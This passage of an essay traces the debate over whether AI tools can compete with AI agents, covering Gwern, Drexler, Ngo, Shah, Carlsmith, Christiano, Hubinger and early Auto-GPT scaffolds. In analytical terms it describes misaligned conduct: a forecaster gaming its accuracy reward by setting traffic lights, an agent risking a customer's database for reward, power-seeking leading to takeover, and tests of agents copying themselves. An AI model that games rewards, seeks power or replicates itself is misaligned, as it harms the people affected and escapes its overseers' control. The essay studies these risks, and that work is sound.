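Gwern's essay extends this reasoning from data to almost every part of machine learning. It sorts the choices by how far they lie from the network's core calculation:

| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one calculation | Which parts of the input to process, how long to compute, what to retrieve from memory | A translation network that returns to the important words of a sentence |
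| During training | Which examples to use next, how far to adjust each parameter | A network that trains more on images it finds hard |
| Collecting data | Which new data to request | A system that searches YouTube for the videos most useful for learning to classify |
| Designing the network | The number of layers, the type of units, other settings | A network that designs other networks by trial and error |
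| In the outside world | Which action or experiment to try | A robot arm that improves its grip over many attempts |

Gwern argues that at every level, a system that makes such choices well will beat one that cannot make them, and that the gains add up. A network that can focus on part of an image classifies better than one that cannot, a network that can choose which images it is given does better still, and so on up to networks that agents have designed. Gwern quotes Jeff Dean of Google, who had a similar list for ordinary computing. Dean proposed using learning wherever engineers relied on a rule of thumb to make a decision, from scheduling jobs to laying out chips.

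Gwern gives two reasons why choosing helps so much. The first is that most data points add almost nothing. A network that has seen a million miles of motorway will learn little from another million, but one film of a mattress falling off a lorry might teach it a great deal. The second is that data from skilled people have systematic gaps, because skilled people avoid stupid situations. Go players know that a "ladder", a long chase across the board, is hopeless in certain positions, so they do not play it there. A network that has learned only from their games may respond to it badly. Once such a network has strayed into unfamiliar positions, it tends to stray further. Gwern cites 2010 work by Ross and Bagnell in which the total loss from imitation grows with the square of the time, so a task ten times as long can produce 100 times the loss.

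The other reason is that some successes are too rare to appear in any passive dataset. Suppose a robot arm needs the right 20 movements in a row to grip a cup, and has 10 options for each. Random movements will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so a dataset of them would contain no successes to learn from. An arm that could tell after each movement whether it was getting closer would need at most 200 attempts, though most of this difference comes from the feedback rather than from agency alone. Gwern's own example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that an agent exploring at random hardly does better than no agent.

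Gwern's best-known example of a system that improved by acting is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the next move in a collection of human games, which Gwern counts as the work of a tool. It then played against itself and learned from who won, which let it explore positions not found in those games. Gwern credits this self-play with raising it from professional to superhuman level. The newsletter *2016 News* describes its rapid progress from a low professional level in October 2015 to a four-to-one win over the champion Lee Sedol the following March, and later to 60 straight wins in fast online games against many of the top players.

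These dates do not isolate the effect of self-play, because the October 2015 version already used it, along with a search through possible continuations. But self-play clearly helped, because it let AlphaGo try an unpopular move and discover that it was good, which a system that only imitates human players cannot do.

Self-play also differs from the agency that alignment researchers worry about. AlphaGo had a goal, but it experimented on a simulated board with exact rules, where losing did no harm. In the match against Lee, a DeepMind programmer placed its stones on the real board. With a good simulator, developers can therefore sometimes get the benefit of trial and error during training and still deploy the result as a tool. They had such a simulator for Go, but to train a system to run a company or treat a disease, they would need either a much better model of the world or experiments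 in the world itself.

### Are tools a special case of agents?

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents cannot do worse than tools:

1. An agent can choose to take no action except to give answers, and it then behaves exactly like a tool.
2. Where acting does not help, the agent can make this choice and do as well as the tool.
3. Where acting helps, the agent can act and do better.
4. Therefore the best agent always matches or exceeds the best tool.

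The best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any part of it. If T is the set of behaviours open to a tool, A is the larger set open to an agent that contains T, and V(x) is the value of behaviour x, then the maximum of V over A is at least its maximum over T.

Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where it should stop acting, and that it operates long enough to make up for its losses from exploring. For example, suppose a tool earns its owner $100 a day, while an agent earns $110 a day but first loses $1,000 on actions that turn out badly. The agent catches up with the tool after 100 days. On a 60-day job, the owner earns $400 more with the tool.

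The proof also doesn't show how large the difference is. Gwern concedes that someone could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent. By the same reasoning, a company that is free to break the law can always match a company that obeys it, since it can choose to obey, but that doesn't mean honest companies will all go bankrupt. How far they fall behind depends on how often breaking the law is profitable and on who gets caught. Likewise, only evidence can settle how far AI tools fall behind agents, and systematic measurements of that gap appeared only in 2024 to 2026.

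A more serious weakness is that the agent may not count its failures as costs. Suppose the agent in the example has paid off its $1,000 and now brings in $10 a day more than the tool, but each day it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erasing a customer database that would cost $50,000 to restore. The expected loss is $50 a day, so its owner is $40 a day worse off than with the tool. An agent that counted this loss could go back to giving advice, as step 2 of the proof requires. But an agent rewarded only for its earnings would carry on, because acting still earns it more reward. The proof works only if the agent and its owner assign the same value V to each behaviour, and ensuring that they do is the problem alignment research is trying to solve.

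Gwern's first assumption is also less plausible for rare failures. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure each day would experience one about every three years, so it might not have experienced one before it makes a decision that matters. If the failure is irreversible, the agent can't learn from it in time to prevent the damage.

Customers may still choose agents over tools. If somebody else pays for the database, the owner still gains $10 a day by using the agent. The cost of failures favors tools only to the extent that the people choosing between the two bear it, whether through lost business, lawsuits, insurance or regulation.

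Gwern acknowledges other drawbacks. Systems with more choices are harder to build and can need much more computing to train. Their data efficiency may be better or worse, since they also have to learn how to choose. Gwern writes that reinforcement learning "is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but recommends it for controlling complex things because the alternatives are worse. Gwern expects agents to eventually perform better, by a margin that probably grows as hardware improves and tasks become harder.

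### What counts as an action

The claim about thinking depends heavily on how broadly Gwern uses the word "action". At the start of the essay, Gwern defines a tool AI as a system that performs informational tasks such as classification, while people approve and execute anything that affects the world. Later, Gwern counts it as an action when a network attends to one part of an image, computes for longer on a hard case or picks its next training example. A network that reads chest X-rays could do all of these things and still output only a diagnosis, leaving a doctor to decide on the treatment. It would be a tool by the opening definition, and the abilities that Gwern counts as agency would make it a better one.

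Attention, the ability that has spread furthest, does not require trial and error. Most modern networks calculate a weight for each part of their input, and training adjusts these calculations to reduce the error of the output. This process does not favour one state of the outside world over another, so it is not goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense. The halving method is not goal-directed either, because it picks each setting for the information that the firing will yield, without favouring any particular value for the threshold.

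Much of Gwern's evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws. Systems that can choose their computations and data do learn better than systems that cannot, but this doesn't mean that systems with goals for the world learn better, because a designer can often provide the useful choices without giving the system such goals. A company that wants a non-agentic AI has to give up a recommender like YouTube's, but it can keep attention mechanisms, active learning and automated design.

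This reply is weakest at the outermost level of Gwern's list. A learner that experiments on the world also changes it, and a learner rewarded for accurate predictions may find that some changes make prediction easier. Gwern notes this problem for oracles. Suppose a traffic forecaster is rewarded for accuracy and may also set the traffic lights to learn how drivers respond. It could turn every light on the motorway's slip roads red and then predict an empty motorway with complete confidence. A forecaster that only chooses which old recordings to study could not do this. To get the benefits of experiments without this risk, designers need either a way to reward information about the world as it is or a person who approves each experiment, and waiting for that approval brings back the delay that Amdahl's law describes.

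Gwern argues that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary" (a reference to Descartes's separation of mind from body) between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and so would probably object to drawing a line anywhere on the list. The more layers a system models and controls, the more it can do. Google Maps, again the example, only displays routes, but it displays them for drivers to follow, and when many do, they change the traffic. Sending each driver along the route that is best for that driver can make everyone's journey slower.

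In a footnote, Gwern calls Google Maps a possible "secret agent". Google presumably tests versions of the product on users and keeps the ones that increase usage and advertising revenue. Over time, this selects outputs for their effects on people, even though nobody designed the route planner to do that. If that is right, the standard example of a tool is already part of an agent. But the goal of increasing usage and revenue then belongs to the company's process of testing and selection, much as the goal of delivering parcels belonged to the parcel company and not to its planning software. The example is a good reason to examine whole organisations, but it does not show that the goal makes the planner better at finding routes.

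Whether a boundary exists also depends on how engineers build the system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents built on language models have one between a learned core, which makes predictions, and a scaffold, which keeps track of the task and carries out the steps. The two parts exchange text or other symbols. According to the paper, this split makes the systems easier to assemble and govern, but it can also create bottlenecks and make them sensitive to what the parts exchange. Brains, by contrast, embed prediction in layers of control that are continually calibrated by the consequences of action. The paper therefore treats the boundary as a trade-off between autonomy, robustness and oversight. This partly supports Gwern, because keeping the boundary may make a system perform worse, but it also means that designers can choose to keep it.

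Gwern assumes that such a choice would be too great a disadvantage in a competitive market. Eric Drexler, whose 2019 report the essay links to, disagreed and argued that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

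## 2018 to 2021: whether a safe design must also be competitive

### General capability without a general agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how companies already sell AI, as services such as translation, image recognition and search. Each service performs a bounded task with bounded resources. Drexler expected the range of services to grow until it covered everything people can do, at a human level or above. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

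Drexler reasoned that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can also automate AI research piece by piece, so the range of services can keep growing. A customer who needs something new can then order a new service, and no single system has to be able to do everything. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the same role as "general" in AGI.

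CAIS includes agents such as self-driving cars, which Drexler counted as products like any other. He considered only one kind of agent unnecessary, a general system that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. Customers want a car driven, a theorem proved or a spacecraft designed, and none of these services needs every skill at once. A self-improving general agent would need all the same functions, plus the means to develop new ones, and developers could no longer test or replace its parts separately. Drexler concluded that such an agent would be harder to build and would offer customers nothing extra.

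Translation was his example of a service that could be superhuman and still safe. A translation system may need extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task ends once it has translated the text it was given. If developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, they penalise any computing it spends on other matters.

This model is consistent with much of Gwern's evidence that systems learn more by acting, because the system that learns need not be the one that acts. If 1,000 self-driving cars send their data to one development centre, the centre gathers in a day what a single car would gather in 1,000 days, and the training cost is split across all 1,000 cars. Developers can also test the next version before any car uses it.

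Drexler also addressed the delay that human review causes. He distinguished people who take part in a step from people who set its objectives or monitor its results. He argued that only the first group slows the work, so basic AI research could run at full speed while people steered and monitored it. He agreed that machines would take over missile defence and share trading because of their speed. But he expected people to stay in charge of strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options. Strategy can also be developed slowly even when it provides for a swift response, as with US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades.

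Drexler proposed to keep such an adviser from manipulating its clients by scoring its advice by what would happen if the client followed it. But he warned that if developers measure success by demand, competition could favour advice that appeals to clients over advice that serves them, as already happens with news stories. A safe adviser can therefore lose customers to another adviser, even if no agent is on the market.

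Drexler thought people would probably build general agents "unless actively prevented", because so many wanted to realise the dream of AGI and advanced services would make the job easier. He hoped the same services would by then provide enough security to contain the agents.

### Ngo's objections

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that the services would stay both safe and competitive, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can rival a unified agent.

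Ngo gave writing the critique itself as an example of a task that does not divide well. His overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, kept changing as he wrote, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that an AGI might consist of modules. But if people had to specify what each module does, or even understand it, he expected the result to be much less competitive than a system that learns its own internal divisions. Networks trained end to end were already outperforming systems whose parts people had designed.

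People also use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it takes less work to build them once, and less still if the resulting system can pick up new tasks without retraining. Ngo argued that such a system is no longer a bounded service.

If the services remain separate, something has to combine them for each new task. Ngo pictured an overseer, a service that allocates work to the others, and thought it would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans. If the overseer has a goal, it can use all the other services to pursue it. He guessed Drexler would reply that the overseer could consist of bounded services, so the dispute again depends on how well tasks can be divided.

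Ngo and Drexler also disagreed about who would stay in charge. Ngo argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it. The company might then become a single system with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But he expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful lost trust in them and forced them out. A board of directors could do that if it noticed that executives only added delay, so Drexler's prediction depends on boards continuing to value human judgement.

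Ngo thought technical researchers should mostly study agents, even if Drexler was right about which systems would come first. He argued that unified agents would eventually overtake collections of services, and that the world should not rely on global coordination to prevent people from building such agents. He also thought the larger risk, from agents, offered more room for improvement. Reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, more than the 4.5 points removed by reducing a 5% risk by nine tenths.

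Four years later, Drexler restated his model with large language models in mind, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Ngo's forecast has held up better on one point, since a single language model now translates, writes programs and drafts contracts. But a model can have many skills without having an open-ended goal, so this is weak evidence about whether such goals help.

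### Would people build goal-seeking systems anyway?

In January 2019 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah reviewed the reasons people might have for building AI with goals. He distinguished acting from having goals, and suggested that a system that has learned to imitate a person can act without being goal-directed itself. A reader objected that a system imitating a goal-directed person would have to work out what serves that person's goal in any new situation, and would then be pursuing the goal too.

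The economic argument is that people have goals, so they will want machines that pursue those goals. Shah replied that the person and the machine must pursue a goal together, but the machine need not do so on its own. For example, a person could give the machine an instruction each morning, and the machine would plan only as far as that evening. He did not claim this would be safe, since very powerful planning could do great harm in a day. He also granted that if the machine were much more intelligent than the person, letting it make most of the decisions would probably be best.

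Shah thought a better argument was that pursuing a goal leads to methods nobody has thought of. His example was AlphaGo's move 37 in a game against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players. Goal-directed search is one of the few known ways to exceed human performance. Shah still thought it was worth looking for other ways, such as a system that learns how people reason and then reasons for longer than any person could.

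Others pointed to reinforcement learning, then the most promising route to superhuman performance. In theory, it produces a system that maximises reward over the whole future. Shah observed that the systems of the time mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before, within short episodes. To train an AI as a chief executive this way, developers would need to have it attempt the whole job many times. He concluded that they would probably need another method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

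Shah gave less weight to two other arguments. The first is that humans are both intelligent and goal-directed, which Ngo also noted, but humans are a single example and evolution produced them by blind search. The second is that goals make a system predictable, just as we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting any of his moves. Shah replied that being able to predict a catastrophe is not a reason to build the system that causes it.

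On balance, Shah expected people to build goal-directed AI by default, because they can easily phrase what they want as a goal. He took this as a reason to look for other designs with the same abilities. A reader suggested another incentive. A group could build an agent whose goal every member had checked, which would make it easier for them to cooperate and so to compete with other groups.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made incentives one premise of a larger argument. It says that by 2070:

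1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful agentic systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned versions that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

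Carlsmith's discussion of incentives begins with the usefulness of agents. Nobody can spell out every step of a large project in advance, so a machine that makes its own plans can do work that would otherwise need a human manager. An equally useful non-agentic design would weaken premise 2, and with it the argument, even if agents could still be built. But premise 3 makes it harder for the safe design to compete, because buyers compare it with the agent as it appears to them before it has failed.

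*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a similar position on incentives. According to the paper, it is "not at all obvious" that a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but people will probably choose to build increasingly agentic systems.

### How much can safety cost?

If people do have strong reasons to build agents, a safe design that does less may go unused. Christiano argued in *Desiderata for AI alignment* that safety is not enough, since anyone can avoid building a dangerous AI by building a spreadsheet instead. The question is therefore how much they have to sacrifice for safety.

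Christiano would count an alignment method as a success if the share of resources it takes falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. For example, if safety takes the square root of a project's total resources, a project with 100 units uses 10 of them on safety, or 10%, while a project with 1,000,000 units uses 1,000, or 0.1%. A rule that a person must approve every decision fails this test. The resources it takes rise in proportion to the number of decisions, so its share of the total does not shrink, and grows if everything else needs fewer resources.

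He was this strict for two reasons. It is hard to predict how uncompetitive a method will be, and easy to assume that it will probably be fine. A method that rules out some technique is obviously at a competitive disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage is unknown. A non-agentic design is a clear example, because it rules out selecting actions for their outcomes.

Christiano's other reason was that nobody can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone. If safety makes systems less efficient, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe. Countering this through regulation is difficult but possible within one country. The problem is worse between countries, because a country that holds back its own AI industry may fall behind a less careful rival.

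These are reasons to want a competitive method, but a less competitive one could still be useful. Christiano expected society to be willing and able to accept some disadvantage for the sake of alignment, which he called the alignment tax, but thought that each increase in it would make coordination harder. A commenter on *AI alignment landscape*, his post about a 2019 talk, noted that the talk's diagram included strategy and policy work to help people pay this tax.

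### Microscope AI and STEM AI

Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 proposals applied a similar standard, using four tests. The first two asked whether a system that really pursued its training objective would do what people want, and whether training would produce such a system. The other two asked whether the approach was competitive in training and in the finished system's performance. Doing nothing would be safe, but Hubinger called it "equally unacceptable" because it leaves the world no better off than it would be by default.

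Hubinger thought a safe system should reduce the overall risk, and gave three ways it might. It could show others how to build safe advanced AI, help with alignment research, or give its owners a decisive strategic advantage that they then use to reduce the risk. The first two do not require the system to outsell agents, so non-agentic AI could meet this standard even if it failed a test of market share.

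*Microscope AI* is the least agentic of the 11 proposals. Developers train a network to predict some data, then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. For example, a network might learn to predict which patients will develop a kidney disease. If researchers found that it relied on an early sign nobody had noticed, doctors could start testing for that sign. The network would never recommend a treatment, and the hospital might not need to run it again.

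The tools must also confirm that the network is only modelling the data, not searching for ways to reach some objective. Hubinger was unsure that this distinction holds, because a model of the world that can answer "what is the best action for agent A?" probably has to search for the action. Karnofsky's proposal raised the same worry, since its prediction step might already contain dangerous planning.

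Hubinger thought training the predictor would probably be competitive, given the success of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It was unclear how much it would cost to extract what the network had learned. Whether microscope AI would perform well enough was even less certain, and depended on what people wanted AI for. It could not provide fine motor control, or help with large numbers of small decisions that would be too expensive to have people make. If people mainly wanted help with a few important decisions, such as those in running a company or directing AI research, Hubinger thought microscope AI had a good chance of competing.

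Suppose a well-informed decision takes a person an hour and costs $200. A company that makes 50 such decisions a year pays $10,000 for them, which is trivial if each is worth millions. Handling a million customer requests the same way would cost $200 million. The same design can therefore be competitive for a few high-stakes decisions but far too expensive for routine customer service. Drexler's distinction between strategic and tactical decisions leads to a similar conclusion.

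*STEM AI* restricts the subject matter instead. Developers train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics and use interpretability tools to check that it considers nothing else. Because it has no model of people, it should be much less able to deceive them. It might still search for solutions internally, so it is safe only if developers can prevent that or confine the search to the problem it was given.

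Hubinger expected the restriction to limit STEM AI's uses severely. But a system that solved protein folding or developed nanotechnology might be worth more than any other form of advanced AI, and people who wanted AI for such benefits might not miss the uses it ruled out. However, STEM AI cannot help to align later systems, because that would require it to think about humans. Hubinger warned that its discoveries could make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to align. STEM AI could therefore succeed commercially and still make the world less safe.

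Neither verdict is an outright rejection. In 2020 Hubinger considered it an open question whether building powerful AI required explicitly training agents, and suggested that a system might acquire agency by imitating people.

### When a firm chooses the agent

In the comments on Shah's follow-up post, *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, one commenter pointed out that a chance of catastrophe makes a system less economically efficient. People might build it anyway because they underestimated the danger or were in a race. A small model shows when people would build such a system.

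Suppose a firm can buy either an agent or a non-agentic system that never causes a serious accident. The agent brings in extra value V, but has a probability p of failing badly. L is the loss that the firm itself would bear, and F is any sanction it expects for using an agent. The firm chooses the agent when

V > p × L + F.

With V = 30, p = 1%, L = 1,000 and F = 0, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The firm gains 30, so it comes out 20 ahead on average and chooses the agent.

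Now suppose a failure would cost 10,000 in total, including the firm's 1,000. The expected total loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so each such choice leaves the world 70 worse off on average. The choice is still in the firm's interest because other people bear nine tenths of the damage.

The firm would stop using the agent only if p rose above 3%, because 0.03 × 1,000 = 30. If we count everyone's losses, the agent stops being worthwhile at 0.3%. When p is between these two figures, a well-informed, self-interested firm will use an agent that does more harm than good. A firm that underestimates p will use the agent at even higher risks. If p is actually 5%, the firm loses 20 on average, but it will still use the agent if it believes p is 1%.

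A sanction of just over 20 for using the agent would change the firm's decision. If the firm instead pays a fine only after a failure, the fine has to be above 2,000, because the firm has a 1% chance of paying it. But a firm with total assets of 1,500 cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most 15 and it still chooses the agent. From 2023 onwards, people proposed legal limits on agents to close gaps like this one.

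Competition can also raise V. Suppose the firm's rivals have adopted agents, and it will lose a contract worth 25 unless it does too. The agent is now worth 55 to the firm, so the sanction has to exceed 45. Each firm that adopts an agent can therefore raise the sanction needed to restrain the next. Conversely, a rule that binds every firm can be milder, because it removes the fear of losing the contract.

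Even if each developer is very likely to refrain from building a dangerous agent, the industry as a whole may not. If ten developers each have a 0.95 chance of refraining and decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one builds the agent. For the chance that all refrain to reach 0.90, each developer's chance of refraining would have to be about 0.99. In practice the decisions are not independent, since a shared law could lead all ten to refrain and one defection could lead the others to follow.

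How bad this is depends on how likely each agent is to cause a global catastrophe. Suppose ten developers would each build a dangerous agent, but each can be persuaded to refrain 95% of the time. If a single agent is certain to cause a catastrophe, this lowers the risk from 100% to about 40%. If each agent instead has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the risk falls from about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) to about 0.5%, roughly a twentieth of what it was.

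If one agent is enough to cause a disaster, it is therefore mostly true that a safe design leaves the danger in place unless it displaces agents. But if the danger grows with the number of agents and the tasks people give them, a non-agentic system that takes over most of those tasks removes much of the danger, even though some agents remain.

### A failure of coordination or of alignment?

Suppose researchers build a capable non-agentic system that is safe, but companies deploy dangerous agents anyway because the agents earn more. On one view, alignment research has succeeded and the companies have failed to coordinate. Similarly, fireproof cladding still resists fire even if builders keep using flammable cladding because the fireproof kind costs twice as much.

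Under Carlsmith's later definition of the alignment problem, a safe design that loses customers could still be part of a solution. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* does not require a solution to be competitive with the systems of extremely incautious developers. It also argues that there are ways to get the benefits of superintelligent AI safely without building superintelligent agents, and that people could give up some of those benefits for safety.

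Drexler's report makes the related argument that unsafe development is best seen as a risk from bad actors if safety need not slow development much. This depends on services being nearly as useful as agents. If they are, the people who still build dangerous agents are probably reckless or malicious, and the police or an export ban might stop them. If agents are far more useful, ordinary companies and governments will want them too, and they will be harder to stop.

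Christiano would reply to the coordination view that the two problems are connected, because the less competitive a safe system is, the more coordination people need. In the model, the agent's advantage is 30, and the firm chooses it unless the sanction is at least 20. If researchers improve the non-agentic system until the agent's advantage falls to 15, a sanction of 5 is enough. If they reduce the advantage below 10, the firm chooses the safe system with no sanction at all. Technical progress and political coordination can therefore substitute for each other.

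Whether the problem is called an alignment failure or a coordination failure still affects who should act and what counts as progress. If it is an alignment failure, researchers should look for a cheaper design, and Ngo's doubts about global coordination are a reason to put most of the effort there. If it is a coordination failure, the same money might do more good in regulation, liability law or treaties. A laboratory that calls it an alignment failure can keep selling agents while it waits for a better method, whereas one that calls it a coordination failure can say that it will stop when its rivals do.

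The label also determines what it means to say that a safe non-agentic design "does not solve the problem". Such a design could solve the problem of how to build a useful AI that does not seek power, even if nobody adopted it. But if the problem is the danger to the world, the design has to be adopted widely enough to matter, or help in some other way, such as by speeding up alignment research. The competition argument applies only to this second problem, and its strength there depends on the size of V.

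## 2020 to 2024: language models began as predictors and were turned into agents

From 2020, language models gave reason to think that V, the extra value an agent brings to whoever deploys it, might be small. The most impressive AI systems of the 2010s, such as AlphaGo, had learned by pursuing a goal, and each could do only one kind of task. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it introduced in 2020, only to predict text, but the model could also translate, answer questions, correct grammar and write passable news articles.

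### A general system without a goal

A language model in training reads the start of a passage and gives a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the next word after some phrase is "rain" 70% of the time. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of about 0.61, if we use natural logarithms and treat all other words as one outcome. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average penalty of about 0.76. Exaggerating raises the average penalty, so training pushes the probabilities towards the real frequencies.

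A language model trains on text that was written before training began, so its predictions can't change the words that come next. In that respect it resembles an image classifier that only matches its data, and the penalty for wrong predictions doesn't give it a goal for how the world should be.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed how people could give a language model a task without retraining it. A user who wanted grammar corrected would type a few faulty sentences, each followed by a corrected version, and then one more faulty sentence. GPT-3 would then produce the likeliest continuation, which was a corrected sentence. The method had some odd failures, such as changing the meaning of a sentence about renting a house by removing the word "cheap".

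Neither side of the earlier debate had quite expected a system like GPT-3. Drexler had pictured many separate services, but GPT-3 was a single system with many skills. Gwern had argued that the best systems would choose their own data and experiments. GPT-3 used attention, the innermost choice on Gwern's list, but it did not choose its training data or run experiments in the world.

OpenAI's researchers already doubted that prediction would be enough. They noted in their paper that the training objective weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. They suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions". They expected pure prediction to reach its limits, and proposed learning an objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, or adding images. OpenAI had done all three by 2023.

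### The model and the characters it writes

GPT-3 did not fit well into the existing categories of agent, genie and oracle. Scott Alexander discussed these categories in *Janus Simulators*, an Astral Codex Ten post about an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who argued that GPT is a *simulator*. On this view, the model is like the laws of physics, which govern how a wolf moves but do not have the wolf's goal of catching a deer. The model contains rules for how text continues, and some of that text describes characters with goals.

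If a user asks for a negotiation between a landlord who wants to raise the rent and a tenant who wants to lower it, the model can write good arguments for both. It has no more stake in the landlord's success than in the tenant's, and neither character tries to continue after the scene ends. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

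A simulator also differs from an oracle because its training rewards realistic text, whether or not it is true. If a prompt looks like a weak student's exam paper, the most likely continuation is a wrong answer, even if the model is capable of producing the right one. Early tests that asked plain questions could therefore underestimate what these models were able to do.

Gwern preferred to think of GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus objected that such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, for instance by steering every story towards a dull and repetitive ending. Training doesn't reward such steering, because the model's output never affects which passage it sees next. This is a good argument about models that have only learned to predict, but it doesn't cover models that developers later train on the results of what they write.

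The simulator view is also less reassuring about safety than it might seem. A model simulating a character who breaks into computers may write commands that work, and if a program runs them, the damage is the same as if causing it were the model's own goal.

### How a loop makes a predictor act

A model that predicts records of people pursuing goals can also suggest what to do next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (2021) tested this in a simulated household that the model experienced through text. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model on expert sequences of actions, so its training still consisted of prediction. They then gave it goals that people had described in ordinary language, and a program carried out each action it predicted. The model achieved 57% of these goals in settings unlike those it had trained on.

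Larger models could do something similar without special training. In 2023 programmers built scaffolds that worked roughly like this:

1. The user types a goal. The scaffold puts it in a prompt, with a list of permitted commands such as searching the web or saving a file.
2. The scaffold asks the model for the next step, in a fixed format.
3. The model produces a plausible next step, and the scaffold finds the command in it.
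4. The scaffold executes the command and adds the result to the prompt.
5. The scaffold goes back to step 2, unless the command was to stop.

Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, recorded the first round of one such run, on managing investments. The model first output a "thought" that it needed to know the current state of the financial market before allocating a portfolio. It then gave its reasoning and proposed a Google search. In the next round, the model would receive the search results and propose another action.

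The model supplies knowledge of what a competent investor might do, and the scaffold supplies the means to act. The scaffold also maintains the goal by repeating it in every round. If the user changes the one line that states the goal, the same model will help with the new goal, except where its developers have trained it to refuse. Tallinn's "master" program of 2011 would have worked in much the same way.

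In one example from *AutoGen* (2023), which describes a framework for building such systems, an assistant decides what to do on a web page and a separate executor does it. The assistant can move to a new environment with little extra work, because only the executor has to change. A company that sells a good adviser has therefore already built most of an agent.

### The first attempts and why they failed

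Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes a program that chains together a model's thoughts to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Auto-GPT and a similar project, BabyAGI, became popular within days. One user set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity.

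New Atlas' *The insane promise* collected some early results. One user reported that Auto-GPT had built a website in under three minutes. The reporter asked a research agent based on Auto-GPT for ten interesting projects like itself, and it returned an unimpressive list. Joshua Browder gave Auto-GPT access to his finances and was a couple of hundred dollars better off by the end of April, mostly because it had cancelled subscriptions and complained about the wifi on a flight.

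Longer tasks usually went badly. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that AutoGPT often got stuck in loops and that many developers found it unsuitable for production use. According to Wikipedia's *Auto-GPT* article as it stood that May, AutoGPT was poor at dividing a task into parts and forgot how it had done things. For example, it might write a useful program and then never use it.

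Part of the trouble was that errors accumulate. If each step of a task has a 95% chance of success and one uncorrected error ruins the result, a 50-step task succeeds 0.95⁵⁰ of the time, or about 8%. A chatbot with the same error rate seems good because its user sees one step at a time and corrects it. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and the task succeeds 0.995⁵⁰ of the time, or about 78%. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows why the ability to recover from errors matters much more for an agent than for a system that only answers questions.

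Models that had learned mainly from finished text were bad at recovering from mistakes. People rarely publish their failed attempts, and no one had written about the particular situation that Auto-GPT's mistakes had just created. A wrong search result in the prompt also made further wrong text more likely, because the model continued whatever it was given. Limited memory made recovery even harder. The standard version of GPT-4 could process about 8,000 tokens at once, so if each round added 1,000 tokens, the scaffold had to start dropping or condensing earlier rounds after about eight.

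Some agents did better. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) tested Auto-GPT-style agents on online decision tasks and found that they beat models trained by imitation specifically for those tasks. GPT-4 did best, and improved further when it received suggestions from a specialised model. But other evaluators built four simple agents that year, gave them 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves, and found that they could complete only the easiest. For most purposes, people were still much better off using GPT-4 as a tool than letting it run as an agent.

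Developers later changed this by letting models attempt long tasks in software or on the web and rewarding the attempts that succeeded. They had already used reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions, but the reward usually depended on how people rated a single answer. Training on long tasks exposes a model to its own mistakes and teaches it to recover from them. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025 to do things like fill in forms and order goods online, combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning.

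In Auto-GPT, the goal was a line of text that the user could read and edit. Training that rewards results makes the model itself more goal-directed, so part of the agency is now inside the model. The goal may still be narrow, such as making a program pass its tests.

### Could pure predictors keep up?

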